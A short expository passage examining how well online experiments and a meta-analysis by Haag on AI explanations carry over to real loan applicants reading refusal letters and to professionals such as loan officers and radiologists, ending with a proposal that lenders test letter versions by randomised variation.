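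Online experiments imitate an applicant reading a refusal letter reasonably well, since both involve untrained people reading a short text once. But participants are usually judging a stranger's case and lose little if they are wrong. A real applicant knows which debts are theirs, has a strong reason to look for mistakes and can take time to request documents. They may also be upset, or assume that the bank must be right. Some of these differences would help a real applicant find an error and others would hinder them, so the experiments could understate or overstate how many would find one.

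The experiments are a weaker guide to professional work. Loan officers and radiologists use the same system for months and can learn where it fails, while most participants use one for a single session. Haag excluded studies in which people received explanations only after finishing a task, so the meta-analysis cannot show how much people might learn from them. It also measured only accuracy, but a bank may want explanations for other reasons, such as defending a decision to a regulator.

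Most of this research also concerns people who use an AI system's advice to make a decision. A refused loan applicant is not using the bank's model in this way. For them, an explanation is useful if it leads to a corrected file, a successful challenge or a better second application. A lender could test its explanations by randomly varying its refusal letters, provided every version met its legal duties, and counting how many recipients achieved each outcome.
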